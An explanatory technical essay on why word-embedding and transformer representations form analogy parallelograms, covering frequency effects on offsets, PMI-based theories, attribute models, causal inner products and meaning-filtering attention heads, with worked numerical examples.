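The experiment is good evidence that frequency can change an offset, since the kinds of sentence in which *boy* appeared stayed the same. But the changes are modest, and the experiment doesn't isolate frequency perfectly, because doubling the sentences also doubles every other word in them, including *girl* wherever the two words occur together. GloVe's training involves some randomness, so repeated runs on the unaltered corpus would have shown how much offsets vary between runs. The 1.8% change for *man* and *woman* gives only a rough idea of that variation.

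Wang and colleagues also removed a dominant direction before removing the gender direction. They tested the vectors in a program that decides which person a pronoun refers to, using sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." With unaltered GloVe vectors, the program scored about 29 points higher on one type of sentence when the right answer matched a gender stereotype than when it contradicted one. Removing only the gender direction narrowed the gap to about 20 points when they removed it from just the gender-neutral words, and to about 10 when they removed it from every word. Removing the dominant direction first and then the gender direction narrowed it to about 8.

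That improvement is weaker evidence about frequency than the retraining experiment. The procedure tries removing each dominant direction in turn and selects the one whose removal makes male-biased and female-biased words hardest to tell apart. For GloVe, it selected the second direction. The procedure doesn't check whether the selected direction tracks frequency, so that direction may also contain other information that matters for gender.

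### When does averaging cancel the frequency part?

Whether averaging many offsets removes the effect of frequency depends on the word pairs. A made-up embedding with two numbers per word illustrates this. The first number is 0 for male words and 2 for female words. The second is the base-10 logarithm of the word's count, so a word that occurs 100,000 times gets 5.

| Pair | First word | Second word | Offset |
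|---|---|---|---|
| *actor : actress* | (0, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, −1) |
| *widower : widow* | (0, 3) | (2, 4) | (2, 1) |

Each offset is the sum of a relation part, (2, 0), and a frequency part, (0, −1) or (0, 1). The relation parts are identical, but the cosine between the full offsets is only 0.6. Adding the *actor*-to-*actress* offset to *widower* also does not give the position of *widow*. It gives (2, 2), the position of a female word a hundred times rarer.

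The average of the two offsets is (2, 0), which is the relation part alone. The frequency parts cancel because the female word is rarer in one pair and more common in the other.

Now let the first number be 0 for singulars and 2 for plurals:

| Pair | First word | Second word | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat : cats* | (0, 5) | (2, 4) | (2, −1) |
| *otter : otters* | (0, 4) | (2, 3) | (2, −1) |
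| *newt : newts* | (0, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, −1) |

Each plural is a tenth as common as its singular, so the average offset is still (2, −1), and a thousand more pairs of this kind would not change it. In general, if r is the relation part, f is the frequency direction and gᵢ is the gap in log frequency within pair i, then

oᵢ = r + gᵢ f, and the average offset is r + (average gap) × f

Averaging over more word pairs reduces only the random variation in the frequency gap between the two words. If the gaps average zero but typically differ from zero by 1, the average over 100 pairs is typically off by about 0.1. If the words on one side of the relation are systematically rarer, adding pairs doesn't remove that difference. Counting how often the words appear in the training text would reveal it without any vectors.

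The plurals also show a weakness in pairing consistency, which compares true pairs with shuffled ones. All three true offsets are parallel, so their cosines are 1. Pairing *cat* with *otters*, *otter* with *newts* and *newt* with *cats* gives the offsets (2, −2), (2, −2) and (2, 1), whose cosines average about 0.54. The true offsets are much more consistent, even though only frequency links *cat* to *cats* in this embedding. Common nouns tend to have common plurals in real text too, so frequency could explain some of the high consistency that Fournier and colleagues found for inflections.

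Projecting the frequency direction out of every vector would turn all five offsets in this example into (2, 0). In a real embedding, the relation part of an offset may point partly along the estimated frequency direction, and the projection would then remove some of the relation too.

### Frequency in the hidden states of transformers

Transformers also encode word frequency, some of it in very few entries of the hidden state. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) examines BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in missing words. Outlier dimensions are entries with unusually large parameters across layers. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, disabling two of them, out of 768 entries in BERT, cut accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while disabling two random entries made no difference.

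They then ran BERT on Wikipedia text and compared the size of these two entries at each token with the token's frequency in the training data. Both entries correlated with frequency much more strongly than random entries did. The correlation was strongest in layers 4 to 6 for one entry and in the earliest layers for the other.

If an entry in the hidden state grows with token frequency, subtracting a rare word's state from a common word's should leave a difference in that entry. This is an inference, because Puccetti and colleagues measured individual states, not the differences between them. The inference also implies that the frequency part of an offset depends on the layer the offset comes from.

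Frequency also affects hidden states by spreading them out. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) ran BERT on ten sentences for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere that held each word's ten vectors. The sphere's radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A word's vectors also spread out more when it has more senses, but frequency still mattered after they accounted for that.

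The spread makes cosine similarity less reliable for common words. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of sentences that share a word, for which experts had judged whether the word meant the same thing in both. For the most frequent 10% of words, the experts judged 54% of the pairs to have the same meaning, but a cutoff on cosine similarity identified only 25%. An offset computed from one sentence per word therefore probably contains more accidental context when the words are common. Averaging over many sentences would reduce this scatter, but it wouldn't remove a constant shift like the one in the plural example.

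### Common input or common output?

Most current language models predict the next token, so their last hidden state may reflect the frequency of the word they are about to produce instead of the word they have just read. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025), Macocco, Graichen and colleagues examined the last layer of eight such models. In Pythia-12B, 36 of the 5,120 entries in this state had extreme values for most inputs. Setting these entries to zero lowered next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and raised the number of different tokens predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When only those 36 entries were kept, the model predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted *the* in 15,272 of 50,000 cases.

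Versions of Mistral, Llama, OLMo and Qwen behaved similarly, while three other models fitted the pattern less well. BERT shows the reverse effect, predicting more common words when its outlier entries are disabled. Macocco and colleagues suggest that differences in the type of model and the definition of an outlier may explain this.

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes individual neurons that move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. In *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026), Liu, Arora and colleagues argue that such neurons work by writing along a single direction. They searched the unembedding for a vector whose dot product with each token's row best approximates the logarithm of that token's frequency. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models, one such vector reproduced the frequencies well. The vector was absent before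 training and appeared early in training.

Any final hidden state y then splits into two parts at right angles:

y = λd + y_context

and the model's probability for token w is approximately proportional to

(frequency of w)^λ × exp(e_w · y_context)

where e_w is the token's row in the unembedding. When λ is 1, frequency has its full effect, and when λ is 0, it has none. The value depends on how much the context reveals. After "In the Louvre, we can find the", λ is lower than after "In this world, we can find the", which leaves many more continuations open.

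When Liu and colleagues multiplied λ by 0.65 at every token, a small Llama model made 14.3% fewer errors on school mathematics problems. Equally large changes in a random direction only made the model worse. All nine models improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two, and choosing the best of several settings makes gains look larger. The experiment is better evidence that the direction influences output than that weakening it generally improves reasoning.

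### Do steering vectors carry frequency?

The same algebra shows what a frequency part would do in a steering vector. Suppose a researcher adds k(y₊ − y₋), the scaled difference between the final hidden states for two contrasting prompts. This changes λ by

k(λ₊ − λ₋)

If λ is 0.3 for one prompt and 0.2 for the other, the change is 0.1 when k is 1. A token 10,000 times as common as another then gains an advantage by a factor of 10,000^0.1, or about 2.5, from this part of the vector alone. When k is 5, the factor is 10,000^0.5, or 100. If the difference in λ has the opposite sign, this part of the vector favours rare tokens.

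At the last layer, then, the frequency part of an offset depends on how predictable each prompt's continuation is, not directly on how common the prompt's words are. Averaging over many pairs of prompts cancels this part if neither side's continuations are systematically more predictable. If the positive prompts usually have less predictable continuations than the negative ones, some of it remains in the average, as it did with the plurals.

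Steering usually happens at an earlier layer, where this formula doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues define λ only for the final state, and their experiments rescale the frequency direction itself instead of adding a vector made from contrasting prompts. As of late 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether such steering vectors reflect word frequency. One could test this by running a model with and without a steering vector, comparing λ and the frequencies of the tokens it produces, and repeating the comparison with random vectors of the same length.

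### Do relations become linear only when their words occur together often?

A separate claim about frequency concerns when a relation has a simple form inside a model. The relevant frequency is how often the two words of a pair occur together, not how common each word is on its own. A relation could have a simple form whether or not its offsets partly reflect word frequency.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 factual relations, such as countries and their largest cities. For each relation they fitted a linear map, Ws + b, from a hidden state s for the subject to the final hidden state from which the model predicts the answer. Such a map is less restrictive than a constant offset because the matrix W can stretch and rotate s. To score a map, they used it to edit the subject's hidden state and counted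 how often the prediction changed to a chosen alternative. A successful edit might make the model predict that Miles Davis plays the guitar instead of the trumpet.

They compared these scores with how often each subject and its answer occurred together in the training data. Scores averaged above 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. The researchers had checkpoints from eight points in the OLMo models' training, and relations that passed the threshold early usually had good linear maps early too. The scores correlated more strongly with the number of joint occurrences (0.82) than with the subject's own frequency (0.66) or the answer's (0.59).

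These thresholds are not strict requirements, because some relations below them also had good linear maps. A model can also answer correctly about a relation without having a good linear map for it. The linear map from stars to their constellations scored only 44%, but OLMo-7B, when given five examples, named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average.

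Merullo and colleagues also do not claim that co-occurrence causes the linear form, since testing that would require retraining models on altered data. Relations that people write about often may differ from obscure ones in other ways, such as having a single clear answer. For eight commonsense relations, such as fruits and their outside colours, the correlation was only 0.42, though co-occurrence counts are a poorer measure of how often text expresses that kind of relation.

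The link is strong enough to allow rough estimates of frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a program on OLMo-7B to estimate how often an answer had appeared in the training data, mainly from how well linear maps worked. When they applied it to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a program that used only the language model's confidence and accuracy. Individual estimates could be far off. *Princess Diana* appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the program estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

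## Why would a relation become a constant offset at all?

A relation becomes a constant offset when it changes a word's surroundings in the same way for every pair. Suppose that *she* is three times as likely near *queen* as near *king*, and three times as likely near *woman* as near *man*, and that the two pairs' ratios also match for every other neighbouring word. It follows algebraically that an embedding that captures these statistics exactly gives both pairs the same offset. Researchers disagree about why text should have this pattern, and only part of the algebra carries over to a transformer.

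### From word counts to vector differences

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))]

Here p(w, c) is the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of w and c, and p(w) and p(c) are the words' own frequencies. PMI is zero when w and c occur together as often as chance predicts, positive when they do so more often, and negative when they do so less often.

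These made-up counts record how often four words occur near four others:

| | *he* | *she* | *crown* | *street* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| *queen* | 10 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| *man* | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| *woman* | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |

Every row and column sums to 80 and the whole table sums to 320, so the count expected by chance in each cell is 80 × 80 / 320 = 20. The PMI is log(30/20) = 0.41 where the count is 30 and log(10/20) = −0.69 where it is 10.

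Subtracting one row of PMI values from another cancels the frequency of c and leaves a ratio of probabilities:

PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) = log [p(c | queen) / p(c | king)]

where p(c | queen) is the share of *queen*'s neighbours that are c. From *king* to *queen*, the differences across the four columns are −1.10, 1.10, 0 and 0. From *man* to *woman* they are the same. They would stay the same if *man* and *woman* were ten times as common but kept the same mix of neighbours. The frequency effects that researchers have measured in real offsets therefore probably come from approximations in training, or from common and rare words having different neighbours.

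Word2vec never builds a PMI table, but in a separate 2014 paper Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram training approximates one. The program learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour of other words (the context vector, which users generally discard). For each pair found in the text it also draws k random pairs, and it learns to tell the real pairs from the random ones. If the vectors could fit the data perfectly, they would satisfy

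w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Replacing a large table with products of short vectors is called factorising it. If we leave out the constant log k, the table above needs only three numbers per word. Let *king* be (1, 1, 1), *queen* (1, −1, 1), *man* (1, 1, −1) and *woman* (1, −1, −1), and let the context vector for *he* be (−0.14, 0.55, 0). The product of *king* and *he* is −0.14 + 0.55 = 0.41, as required, and similar context vectors reproduce the other columns. The offsets from *king* to *queen* and from *man* to *woman* are both (0, −2, 0).

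*GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* (2014) conjectured that an analogy holds when its two word pairs have the same probability ratio for every context word. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proves this for skip-gram vectors that reproduce the PMI table exactly. The dot product of any context vector with the difference between the two offsets is the difference between the two log ratios. If this is zero for every context word, and the context vectors span the whole space, the offsets must be equal. The proof doesn't explain why the ratios for *king* and *queen* should match those for *man* and *woman*, which is a question about the text the vectors are trained on.

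### A condition on the four words alone

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition that involves only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

This equals log [p(x | y) p(y | x)], so it is high when each word often occurs near the other. To connect it with geometry, they assume that each context vector is a scaled copy of the word vector, with the same scale λ for all words, and that every word has the same probability q of occurring near itself. The squared distance between two word vectors then works out as

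λ |x − y|² = PMI(x, x) + PMI(y, y) − 2 PMI(x, y) = 2 log q − csPMI(x, y)

Pairs with equal csPMI are therefore equally far apart. Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so (a, a*) and (b, b*) must have the same csPMI, as must (a, b) and (a*, b*). The four vectors must also lie in one plane, since folding a parallelogram along its diagonal doesn't change the lengths of its sides.

These conditions aren't quite enough, although Ethayarajh and colleagues state that they are. Suppose *man* is at (0, 0), *woman* at (3, 1), *king* at (1, 1) and *queen* at (4, 0). Opposite sides are equal in length and all four points lie in one plane, yet the offset from *man* to *woman* is (3, 1) and the offset from *king* to *queen* is (3, −1). Under their assumptions, then, equal csPMI is necessary for a parallelogram but not sufficient.

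Their evidence from Wikipedia is suggestive. Across the 14 relations of the Google test set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between pairs (a correlation of −0.70). Capitals of common countries had a variance of 0.35 and an accuracy of 95.4%, while currencies had a variance of 4.01 and an accuracy of 9.2%. But a typical country and its currency occurred together only 19 times, compared with about 3,400 times for a country and its capital, and sparse data could both raise the variance and lower the accuracy. Past tenses don't fit the pattern well, since they had a lower variance than family relations (1.02 versus 2.90) but also a lower accuracy (65.1% versus 83.6%). Over random word pairs, negative csPMI and squared distance correlated at 0.50, whereas the theory predicts an exact linear relationship.

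### Do paraphrases explain analogies?

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from meaning instead of distances. On their account, *man : king :: woman : queen* holds because the word set {*woman*, *king*} paraphrases the set {*man*, *queen*}. Two sets paraphrase each other if the words found around all members of one set have the same distribution as the words found around all members of the other. For any four words and any context word c,

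PMI(b*, c) = PMI(b, c) + PMI(a*, c) − PMI(a, c) + ρ + σ − τ

with three error terms:

- The paraphrase error ρ is log [p(c | a, b*) / p(c | a*, b)], which is zero if the two sets are perfect paraphrases.
- The conditional dependence error σ compares how far a* and b attract or repel each other near c with how far a and b* do.
- The mutual dependence error τ makes the same comparison over the whole text, without regard to c.

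If ρ is small and the dependence errors roughly cancel, the PMI values form a parallelogram. The word vectors then form one too if the step from PMI values to vectors approximately preserves addition.

This account doesn't require context vectors to be copies of word vectors. Allen and Hospedales point out that word and context vectors could be identical only if the PMI table were positive semi-definite, and tables from real text are not. The same objection applies to the assumption by Ethayarajh and colleagues that context vectors are scaled copies of word vectors.

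Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, calculated the error terms on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word sets needed for BATS, such as {*king*, *woman*}, occurred together within a window of five words. The paraphrase error is undefined for the rest. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window performed about as well on BATS as expected.

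Where they could calculate the paraphrase error, it was smaller than the dependence errors but still far too large to explain how the arithmetic picks out the right answer. For each analogy, they ranked about 100 million possible word pairs by how well each paraphrased {a*, b}. The correct pair, {a, b*}, had an average rank between about 700,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. A rank of one million is within the best 1%, but that isn't precise enough to find one word in a vocabulary. The estimates are also noisy because the counts are so sparse.

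The algebra also shows that a parallelogram can be exact while the paraphrase is poor. Every probability that involves two words of the analogy at once appears both in the paraphrase error and, with the opposite sign, in the dependence errors. These probabilities cancel, so the total error depends only on how often single words occur near c. Fournier and Dunbar were more lenient about the step from PMI values to vectors. A linear conversion reproduced the trained word vectors with an average correlation of 0.64, which they thought might be good enough.

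### Words as bundles of attributes

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the ratios to match. It models each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and female, coded as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, if two words have the same value for an attribute, the rate at which they occur together is multiplied by 1 + s, and if their values differ, it is multiplied by 1 − s. The strength s is between 0 and 1 and can differ between attributes.

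Suppose that royalty and gender both have a strength of 0.5. *King* and *queen* share one attribute and differ in the other, so they occur together 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as often as chance predicts. The full table of ratios to chance is:

| | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *king* | 2.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| *queen* | 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| *man* | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
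| *woman* | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

The table has four blocks, and each block is the same small gender table (1.5 and 0.5 in the first row, 0.5 and 1.5 in the second) multiplied by 1.5 if the words share the royalty attribute and by 0.5 if they don't. This is a Kronecker product. Each further attribute repeats the whole table in the same way, so with ten attributes, the table for 1,024 words is built from ten tables of four numbers.

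Taking logarithms turns the products into sums. If αᵢ is a word's value for an attribute, the PMI of words i and j is

PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁ αᵢ₁ αⱼ₁ + γ₂ αᵢ₂ αⱼ₂ + ...

where γ = ½ log [(1 + s) / (1 − s)], or 0.55 for a strength of 0.5.

An embedding has far fewer numbers per word than the table has columns, so it can keep only the patterns that account for most of the table. These are the top eigenvectors. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. In this model the PMI table contains one constant pattern and one pattern per attribute, and nothing else. The gender pattern is 1, −1, 1, −1 for *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*. Apart from a number that all words share, each word's vector is therefore

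(√γ₁ × first attribute, √γ₂ × second attribute, ...)

Going from *king* to *queen* changes only the gender entry, from 0.74 to −0.74, and so does going from *man* to *woman*. Strong attributes have the largest eigenvalues, so even vectors with few dimensions include them, and adding dimensions brings in weaker ones. This matches a known pattern in real embeddings, where analogy accuracy rises with the number of dimensions and then levels off.

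The model also explains why PMI works better than raw ratios. A table of raw ratios also contains patterns that are products of attributes. The product of gender and royalty, for example, is 1 for *king*, −1 for *queen*, −1 for *man* and 1 for *woman*. It falls from *king* to *queen* but rises from *man* to *woman*, which breaks the parallelogram. The strength of such a pattern is the product of the attributes' strengths, so attributes of strength 0.9 and 0.8 create a pattern of strength 0.72, which enters the embedding long before a real attribute of strength 0.1. Taking the logarithm removes these patterns. On Wikipedia, Korchinski and colleagues found that embeddings built from log ratios consistently solved more analogies than embeddings built from raw ones.

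In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found that analogies survived when they removed the text in which the two words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*, occurred together. This seems to count against any explanation based on co-occurrence, but the attribute model explains it. With eight attributes there are 256 words and 65,536 cells in the table, and only 256 of those cells belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The rest still show how words for royal men and royal women differ in which other words they occur with. In general, for a vocabulary of N words, the attribute eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, while deleting the pairs shifts an eigenvalue by at most about √N. With a million words, the eigenvalues are in the millions and the shift is in the thousands. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on Wikipedia counts and found only a slight loss of accuracy.

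The result also holds under other kinds of damage. In a model with 12 attributes, they removed 85% of the words, which eliminated more than 97% of the table, and added random noise. The arithmetic still worked very well once the vectors had at least as many numbers as there were attributes.

This explanation is the most convincing one here because it derives the matching ratios from a plausible assumption and accounts for several findings at once. It also implies that a relation has a constant offset only if it changes the same attributes in the same direction for every pair, which rules out symmetric relations such as "opposite of".

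But the model fits real vectors only loosely. Without noise, its offsets are exactly parallel and the arithmetic passes the honest test, whereas on word2vec the arithmetic mostly fails it. Real attributes are also not independent. Being a monarch and being male, for example, go together in most text. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as *bank*, and attributes arranged in hierarchies. The model explains why offsets in a relation share a component, but doesn't estimate how large that component should be.

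### Attributes that vary continuously

Time and place don't come in two values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extend the theory to such attributes. Their main assumption is that the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the time between them, so *January* and *March* are related in the same way as *June* and *August*. Each row of the table of months is then the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves. If t is the number of the month, its vector is

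(A₁ cos(2πt/12), A₁ sin(2πt/12), A₂ cos(4πt/12), A₂ sin(4πt/12), ...)

The first two entries trace a circle once per year, and later entries oscillate faster. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance in time, which fits the Wikipedia counts well, the amplitudes A₁, A₂ and so on steadily shrink. The circle therefore dominates, and the faster waves add ripples to it. For years of history, which don't wrap around, the same reasoning gives an open curve.

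An attribute therefore produces parallelograms if it is yes-or-no and curves if it is continuous. When months or weekdays lie on a circle, the offset from one to the next changes direction at every step.

A linear probe (a weighted sum of the vector's entries, fitted to known examples) can recover the year even when the vectors for successive years lie on a curve, because a weighted sum of a fairly small number of wave patterns can approximate a steadily rising quantity. Finding a "time direction" with a probe is therefore poor evidence that "ten years later" is a constant offset, since the probe measures change along one direction and ignores how the vectors curve in the others.

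Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They gave Gemma prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776" and recorded the hidden state at the last token. In both cases, the months formed a circle in calendar order and the years formed an open curve. The leading patterns for American states varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. This held in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a related Google model that turns text into vectors.

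In the word embeddings, *May* was out of place because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when calculating the main directions. It was not out of place in Gemma, because the prompt makes its meaning clear. With such a prompt, the arrangement of the months became more circular from layer to layer. But Gemma reads years digit by digit, and years with the same last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, had similar hidden states just because those digits match. For the U.S. states, the strongest pattern separated one-token names from two-token names, such as *New York*, and Karkada and colleagues left that pattern out of the comparison. A hidden state can thus contain regular structure that comes from spelling and tokens rather than from meaning.

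They also deleted all co-occurrences between months. The circle survived in the word embeddings because many other words are seasonal. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and the reverse is true of *beach*. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but number words such as *one* and *two* were not.

This is good evidence about the cause of the circle in word embeddings. The evidence is weaker for Gemma because Karkada and colleagues didn't retrain it on altered text. They compared the shape of its hidden states with a prediction, and a similar shape could have another cause. But they cite several studies which found that language models learn word-pair statistics before more complicated patterns, so it is plausible that these statistics shape a transformer as well.

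### What carries over to next-token prediction

Next-token prediction doesn't summarise which words occur near each other, but a transformer's last step has the same form as the PMI factorisation. With h for the final hidden state and e_w for token w's row of the unembedding, the softmax formula gives

(e_queen − e_king) · h = log [p(queen | text) / p(king | text)]

In a transformer, the rows of the unembedding replace the word vectors, and hidden states replace the context vectors. The corresponding equation is approximate for word2vec but holds exactly for the transformer's own predictions. So if hidden states span the whole space, two pairs of tokens have the same unembedding offset exactly when their probability ratios match after every possible text.

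That is a demanding condition. For example, after "She moved her rook, then her", *queen* is a likely next word and *woman* is not, and the preference for *queen* over *king* has little to do with gender. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) require only that the offsets be parallel, not equally long. The log ratio for one pair must then always be a fixed positive multiple of the log ratio for another, though even this can hold only approximately.

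The theory is harder to apply to hidden states. Korchinski and colleagues assign attributes to words, and each word has one vector. A hidden state belongs to a whole text, so the attributes would have to belong to the text too. Park and colleagues define a corresponding notion for pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,", where switching from one text to the other changes the odds of one concept but not of unrelated ones. They add that such clean pairs are difficult to find in practice.

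*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) theorizes that next-token training produces straight directions because of the training objective combined with gradient descent's built-in tendency to prefer certain solutions. The question is not settled, and *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) says it is still not fully understood why token prediction yields broadly useful representations.

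### Which angles mean anything?

Analogy research depends on cosines, and Park and colleagues show that a transformer's training objective doesn't determine them. If you multiply every row of the unembedding by an invertible matrix A, and every final hidden state by the inverse of A's transpose, the two changes cancel in every dot product. Every prediction stays the same, but the angles between directions can change. For example, the concept directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. A matrix that leaves the first alone and sends the second to (1, 1) raises their cosine to 0.71.

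Parallel offsets stay parallel under every such change. Exact parallelism is therefore a property of the model, while a cosine of 0.3 between two offsets partly reflects the choice of coordinates. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a related theorem. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that make the same predictions or in none of them. Karkada and colleagues note that word2vec has the same freedom in principle, because its word and context vectors can also be changed in ways that cancel out. In both cases, training may still favour some coordinates even though the objective doesn't.

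To choose among the possible geometries, Park and colleagues propose a principle: concepts that can vary independently, such as male or female and English or French, should be at right angles. They call a measure with this property a causal inner product. To estimate one, they assume that learning whether a random word from the vocabulary is French reveals almost nothing about whether it is male or female. This leads to

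⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows, which records how much they vary in each direction. The formula shrinks directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. For example, if the rows have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.6, but their causal inner product is 4/4 − 1 = 0.

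Park and colleagues' theorem allows a family of such measures, and they say they have no principle for preferring the one they use. Their measure also gives every token equal weight, however rare. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) compares equal weighting with weighting tokens by the probabilities the model assigns them, which gives a measure that changes with the text.

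Park and colleagues tested their measure on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 with 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the other pairs in the relation and measured how far the pair's own offset went in that direction. Including the pair in the average would have inflated the agreement. The true pairs lined up with the average much better than 100,000 random word pairs did for every concept except the relation between things and their parts.

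But random pairs are an easy baseline to beat, and Park and colleagues, unlike Fournier and colleagues, did not test shuffled pairs. Park and colleagues' result for countries and capitals could simply reflect the difference between countries as a group and capitals as a group. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair can fit more than one concept. The pairs alone may therefore not isolate the concept a researcher has in mind.

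The measure also changes which vector to add to the final hidden state. Adding the plain unembedding offset from male to female words can also change the odds of a French word, if the gender and language directions overlap. Park and colleagues instead multiply the offset by Cov(γ)⁻¹, which removes the overlap if their assumptions hold. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was *king*. Adding a small amount of the corrected vector made it *Queen*, and larger amounts made it *queen*. The vector raised the odds of *queen* against *king* but hardly affected the odds of *King* against *king*, which differ only in capitalisation.

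Researchers disagree about whether the right angles themselves are meaningful. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues criticise later work that applies the same approach to categories and hierarchies, and report similar results from random data. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two random directions are nearly at right angles, so near-zero values for unrelated concepts are weak evidence. But in Park and colleagues' data, the directions for related concepts overlapped, both for different verb forms and for different pairs of languages, which random vectors would not do.

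All of this concerns the last layer, where the unembedding acts directly on the hidden state. Park and colleagues leave the intermediate layers to future work, and a geometry based on the unembedding may not be right for them.

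## Do hidden states form parallelograms?

Raw hidden states form rough parallelograms at best, but filtering out information unrelated to the relation makes some of them much clearer. Besides meaning, hidden states encode such things as a word's spelling and length, all of which can differ between two pairs in the same relation. In Llama-2-7b, an open model Meta released in 2023, word arithmetic found the right capital city 47% of the time with raw hidden states and 80% of the time after Feucht and colleagues filtered the same states for meaning.

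### One vector per word

The easiest place to look for word vectors in a transformer is the token table, where BERT and GPT-2 have fairly regular offsets for some relations. But the table has no entry for a word that the model splits into pieces, such as *patrolling*, which becomes *pat* and *rolling*. Feucht (2026) explains in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic* that models seem to assemble the whole word's meaning at its last piece. The hidden state there can therefore serve as a word vector.

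For each relation, Feucht and colleagues put the same phrase before every word. They used "She travelled to" for capitals, "You will have to pay in" for currencies and "Here is a random word in English:" for most grammatical relations. Anything the phrase adds equally to every hidden state cancels out of the offsets. But the phrase made a large difference for currencies, probably because *real* on its own doesn't usually suggest Brazilian money.

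They then ran the usual arithmetic on the 14 relations of the Google test set and on a second collection. For *Greece : Athens :: China : ?*, they took the hidden states of the three words at one layer, computed *China* − *Greece* + *Athens*, and checked whether the nearest word was *Beijing*.

### Filtering for meaning

The filter comes from the model's own attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads, which work in parallel and copy information from earlier tokens. A head multiplies an earlier token's hidden state x by two matrices, a value matrix V and an output matrix O, and adds the result, OVx, to the residual stream, weighted by its attention to that token. The product OV therefore determines which parts of the hidden state the head passes on.

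Feucht describes how the group found heads that copy meanings. They gave the model repeated text, such as "I hear the cardinals! I hear the", in which *cardinals* consists of the tokens *card* and *inals*. Then they moved one head's output into an unrelated prompt. If *card* became more likely as the next token, the head was copying tokens. If *inals* became more likely one position later, after *card*, the head was probably copying the whole word. When they moved the outputs of 80 heads of the second kind from one translation prompt to another with different languages, the model translated the first prompt's word into the second prompt's target language almost 40% of the time. This is good evidence that these heads carry meaning, since the spelling differs between the languages.

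To build the filter, Feucht and colleagues added up the matrices of these 80 heads:

L = Σ OV, summed over the 80 heads

They multiplied every hidden state by L before doing the arithmetic. Because L is a matrix, filtering before the arithmetic gives the same result as filtering after it:

Lb − La + La* = L(b − a + a*)

So the filter changes only how much each kind of difference between vectors counts. Let e be the gap between the right answer and the sum, b* − (b − a + a*). Filtering changes this gap to Le. It helps if it shrinks the gap more than it shrinks the distances between the candidate words.

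A made-up example with three numbers per word shows the effect:

| Word | Country (0) or capital (2) | Place | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Greece* | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *Athens* | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| *China* | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| *Beijing* | 2 | −1 | 2 |

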